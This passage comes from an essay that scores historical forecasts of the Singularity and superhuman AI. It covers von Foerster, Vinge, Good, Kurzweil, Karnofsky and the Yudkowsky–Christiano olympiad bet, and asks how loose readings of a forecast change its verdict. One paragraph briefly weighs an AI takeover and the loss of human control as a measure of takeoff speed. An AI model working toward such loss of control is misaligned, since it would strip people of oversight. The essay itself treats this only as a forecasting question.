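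The formula worked well for a generation. It gives about 5.5 billion people for the start of 1993, close to the true figure. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says it began to fail around that year. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people, but the true figure was just over 8 billion.

One way to try to save the forecast is to use its margin of error, which could keep the date open but doesn't fix the population figures. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The later end of that range falls in 2032. Moving the date there and leaving the rest of the formula alone still implies about 33 billion people today, about four times the actual number.

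The second way is to appeal to a condition. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last ...". It didn't, so strictly speaking the sentence is not false. But this condition is almost the same as the forecast, which was that population would keep growing along the curve. If a scorer accepted such conditions, no extrapolation could fail. Good's condition is different because an ultraintelligent machine could exist without setting off an explosion, and his claim would then be false.

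### Verdicts that depend on the wording

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted only that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Suppose somebody builds a superhuman mind in 2028. Vinge was right about the means if chips and methods available in 2023 were enough to build it, but wrong if the builders needed a discovery made in 2027. This version of the prediction can't be judged until such a machine exists, even though its deadline has passed.

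Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI predictions, dismisses Vinge's prediction too quickly. Its entry *Vernor Vinge* quotes his sentence about the means to create superhuman intelligence, then marks it incorrect because 2023 passed "without superhuman intelligence and without the end of the human era". The first reason concerns superhuman intelligence itself, which Vinge predicted in the main text of the paper, rather than the means. The second is fairer, because he wrote in the abstract that the human era would end "shortly after" the means arrived, and more than three years have now passed. The entry also omits his outer limit of 2030. Each of these choices favours the sceptics who compile such lists.

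Vinge's supporters can also choose a definition that makes his prediction look right. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". If starting is enough, and someone dates the start to the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, Vinge was right almost to the month. But takeoff usually means the whole passage to overwhelming influence, so starting wouldn't be enough. The looser definition also suits AI companies, which can then present their products as the fulfilment of a famous prophecy.

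This reading also counts against another of Vinge's predictions. In 1993 he predicted that people would be in the "Post-Human era" "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity. If the Singularity arrived in 2023, he was badly wrong about the speed. On 25 July 2026, Altman said that people were already "in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes this. Anyone who accepts Altman's remark in Vinge's sense can credit Vinge with the right date, but must also conclude that he was wrong about what would follow.

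Whether Good's mechanism looks right depends on what counts as self-improvement. In Good's own terms, the question is open because nobody has built the ultraintelligent machine that would start the process. It is also open in Forethought's terms, because researchers have not settled whether better AI improves AI research enough to overcome diminishing returns. But if "self-improvement" only means that AI helps people build better AI, it is already happening. Altman uses the word in this loose sense when he refers to a "larval version" of it. This usage benefits AI companies by making their progress sound historic, and people who warn about AI by making the danger sound close. The term "transformative AI" can't be used to judge the mechanism, because AI could transform the world without improving itself.

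Vinge gave no deadlines for his symptoms, so a scorer can only say how far they have appeared. He predicted that automation would replace "higher and higher level jobs", and AI now does much of the work of programmers and some of the work of research mathematicians. In his own vocabulary, this prediction looks right so far. As a claim about takeoff, it describes the early part of Davidson's scale, which starts when AI can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks. As a claim about transformative AI, it falls short, because many jobs in 1993 were physical, such as farming and building, and machines still can't do most of those unaided.

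He also expected "true technological unemployment", a more serious symptom than the one that has appeared in some professions. The productivity figures suggest such unemployment has not happened on a large scale. If firms were replacing large numbers of people with machines and producing as much as before, output per hour should be rising much faster than 2.1 per cent a year.

As a third symptom, Vinge expected the Singularity to "loom vaster and vaster" until the idea became commonplace, although its arrival might still be a great surprise. The heads of large AI companies now use the word in interviews, so he was right that the idea would become commonplace. But its popularity is poor evidence that superhuman machines are near, because Vinge and Kurzweil did a great deal to popularize it themselves.

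### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. They chose how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16.

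*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that models from both companies reached gold at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model worked under the same time limits as the students and without tools or the internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

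The wording mattered even for Yudkowsky's forecast, which began as an answer about the "IMO grand challenge", a public competition whose rules required developers to release their AI openly before the contest. OpenAI's model was an unreleased experiment, so it would not have counted under that rule. But Yudkowsky had noticed the rule in 2021, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and said he would stand by his figure for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. A scorer can accept this change because he made it before anyone knew the result.

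Christiano measured the outcome in bits, where a forecaster gains one bit by giving the actual result twice the probability that a rival did. Yudkowsky gained one bit because he had given an AI winning gold a 16 per cent chance and Christiano had given it 8 per cent. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 per cent for that result was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84 per cent. This scoring gives more credit to the forecaster who was less surprised when an unlikely event happens.

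Yudkowsky did not predict the gold medal, though. He gave it a 16 per cent chance, and it came in the last of the four contests. One reader of the post gave it 30 per cent, which was a better forecast than either of theirs. Another said that most people working in deep learning would give a higher chance than Yudkowsky had. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he wanted Yudkowsky's view to be the more unusual one. The result shows that Christiano was too pessimistic about AI and mathematics, but it is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory in particular.

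However, neither company's model solved the hardest problem, problem 6, in 2025. Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem normally picked problem 6 but switched to problem 3 for certain mixtures of subjects. A Google system had solved problem 6 in 2024, with much more time than the students had, but that year the rule picked problem 3, which the system failed to solve. If the rule had always picked problem 6, people could have argued that his 4 per cent forecast had failed a year before the gold medals.

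Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal, which would be a win for Yudkowsky, would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to about 50 per cent. If he gave gold an 8 per cent chance, then to be consistent he would have to lower his probability of a hard takeoff only slightly if there was no gold, to about 28 per cent, because 0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 28 is about 30.

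He gave several reasons not to read much more into it. Few people had invested in theorem proving before, so there was hardly any trend to break. The field also had little economic value, so it was a poor test of whether progress is smooth where many companies compete. The bet settled a question about mathematics but only slightly changed the odds on takeoff.

### Still open

Vinge's outer limit of 2030 is the most important unresolved forecast because it is close and he never changed it. When friends asked him in 2010 whether the world was on schedule, he said he still expected the Singularity within his original dates. He called it the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. If the Singularity hasn't happened by the end of 2030, that qualifier could excuse his forecast only if a real catastrophe came first.

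A supporter might say that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has already met the deadline by another of Vinge's routes, in which people work so closely with computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. But Vinge evidently wanted more than remarkable results from a person and a machine together. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test, and he did not count that as the Singularity.

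Vinge's claims about speed can't be scored until the Singularity happens. His emphasis also changed over time, so a scorer should treat the versions separately. In 1993 he compared the Singularity to the rise of humankind and wondered about change over hours, days and months. By 2010 he preferred a comparison with the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex life appeared over millions of years, and thought the coming era might bring as much change "in decades". He also allowed that intelligence amplification could proceed gradually. The early version fits Bostrom's fast or moderate takeoff, while a change lasting decades would count as slow.

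One detail of Vinge's prediction already looks doubtful. He imagined a sudden awakening that astonishes researchers, one of whom protests that "all our previous models were catatonic". But AI systems reached the silver-medal standard at the olympiad in 2024 and the gold-medal standard in 2025, and helped to prove famous conjectures in 2026. If a superhuman mind appears next year, the systems before it will already have been capable.

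Whether Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 comes true depends heavily on what "human-level" means. If AI must match people at every intellectual task, a single lasting weakness, such as in inventing training methods, would make him wrong. If it only has to do most mental tasks as well as a typical adult, his supporters could claim success today. A fair score requires choosing between these meanings now, while three years remain.

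Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, is nineteen years away. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, applies to superhuman AI the old joke that fusion power is always twenty years in the future. The joke fits forecasters who keep moving their dates, but Kurzweil named calendar years in 2005, so anyone can check them. If Altman was right that the Singularity had come by July 2026, and both men meant the same thing by it, then Kurzweil's date was nineteen years too late.

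Karnofsky gave his forecast in May 2016, so it has more than nine years to run. Because it is a probability, neither result will prove it right or wrong. If transformative AI arrives by May 2036, someone who said 10 per cent will deserve ten times as much credit as a sceptic who said 1 per cent. If it doesn't, the sceptic will deserve only a tenth more. "At least 10 per cent" is even harder to score, because someone who privately thought 90 per cent could have written the same words.

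The proofs of 2026 don't meet his definition. The science test requires AI to work unaided, but a human mathematician worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and a theorem about prime numbers is not a technology that transforms the world. But if "transformative" only means a practically irreversible change to most areas of life, as in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle grade, his forecast might come true much earlier. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, would gain from that reading, since the forecast helped justify its spending on AI.

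World output doesn't yet show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right, because both expected ordinary growth at first. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until an abrupt end, while Christiano expected ordinary growth until a four-year doubling began. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* includes an attempt to bet on this. Yudkowsky thought a four-year doubling was much more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own. Christiano was willing to bet, but they had trouble finding a way for Yudkowsky to win before the world was about to end, when the money would be of little use to him.

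Christiano's new forecast is hard to reconcile with his old one. Suppose world output has been growing by 3 per cent a year and the first one-year doubling begins in January 2028. For a four-year doubling to finish before then, output would have to grow by 83 per cent in 2027 alone. If AI progress becomes explosive as soon as he now fears, and the economy follows quickly, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by his 2018 test. But an AI takeover might not show up in output at all. The takeoff would then probably count as fast under Kokotajlo's definition, which concerns the loss of human control, while Christiano's test might never give a result. Yudkowsky's predictions look better if people judge by control, since he has warned about losing it for years.

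AI's record in mathematics supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Weaker systems came before stronger ones, as Christiano expected. But they had little effect on mathematical research until they could solve problems that defeated experts, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a small technical advance can carry a system over a threshold. In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that after a fast takeoff, people would always be able to find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He is probably right, so earlier systems are weak evidence for a slow takeoff.

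### Do the failures get the same generosity?

If a loose reading is fair for one forecast, it should be fair for every forecast. The table therefore takes each reading that would make a prediction look right, or closer to right, and applies it to a second case.

| Loose reading | Forecast that gains | What else the reading implies |
|---|---|---|
| Surpassing people in one field is enough | Vinge's window, met by the proofs of 2026 | Good's date was right too, because Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 |
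| A start is enough | Vinge's thirty years | Simon was right as well, since machines had started to do human work by 1980 |
| AI that helps people build AI is self-improvement | Good's mechanism | Engelbart's team had self-improving tools in the 1960s, and no explosion followed |
| A large change to society is enough | Karnofsky's forecast | The internet was probably transformative before he wrote |
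| The forecaster's condition was not met | Von Foerster's formula | Good's date is excused, since nobody made a serious effort to build his machine |

Hardly anyone accepts the implications in the last column. Few people say Deep Blue proved Good right, although it surpassed every human at chess, just as a system that proves theorems might surpass every human at that. People seem to treat Vinge's forecast differently because his deadline is still ahead and AI is in the news, whereas Good's deadline has passed and his forecast has a reputation for failure. That is a reason to reject the loose readings for Vinge too.

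The third row is the most awkward for people who believe in an intelligence explosion. If tools that help people make better tools count as Good's mechanism, there are many past examples, and nearly all of them led to steady progress or stalled. On this loose reading, the first half of his claim is true, but his conclusion that an explosion follows looks false. His argument is easier to defend in its original form, which concerns only machines that surpass their designers.

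*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster's article was tongue-in-cheek and was meant to show that people should control population growth before limited resources did it for them. Rocha is a useful but friendly witness, since he discussed the article with von Foerster in person and von Foerster had written letters to help him into graduate school. Cohen objects that von Foerster never allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The article did discuss holding the average family to just over two children, but predicted that this would be extraordinarily difficult. Rocha may well be right about the article's intent, but the formula still gave a population about 25 times too large for the start of 2026.

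Other writers have turned the formula into a claim about technology. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats population growth as the source of new ideas, so that smaller families after 1960 cancelled a singularity that had been on its way. AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. WATTBA's *Doomsday* (2026), an article published on a Dutch technology site six days before the predicted date, presents the formula as a way to think about how fast AI is advancing. Alexander's version may be a good theory of growth. But von Foerster and his colleagues counted people, so a theory about researchers made of software is a new prediction, and the credit or blame for it should go to whoever proposed it.
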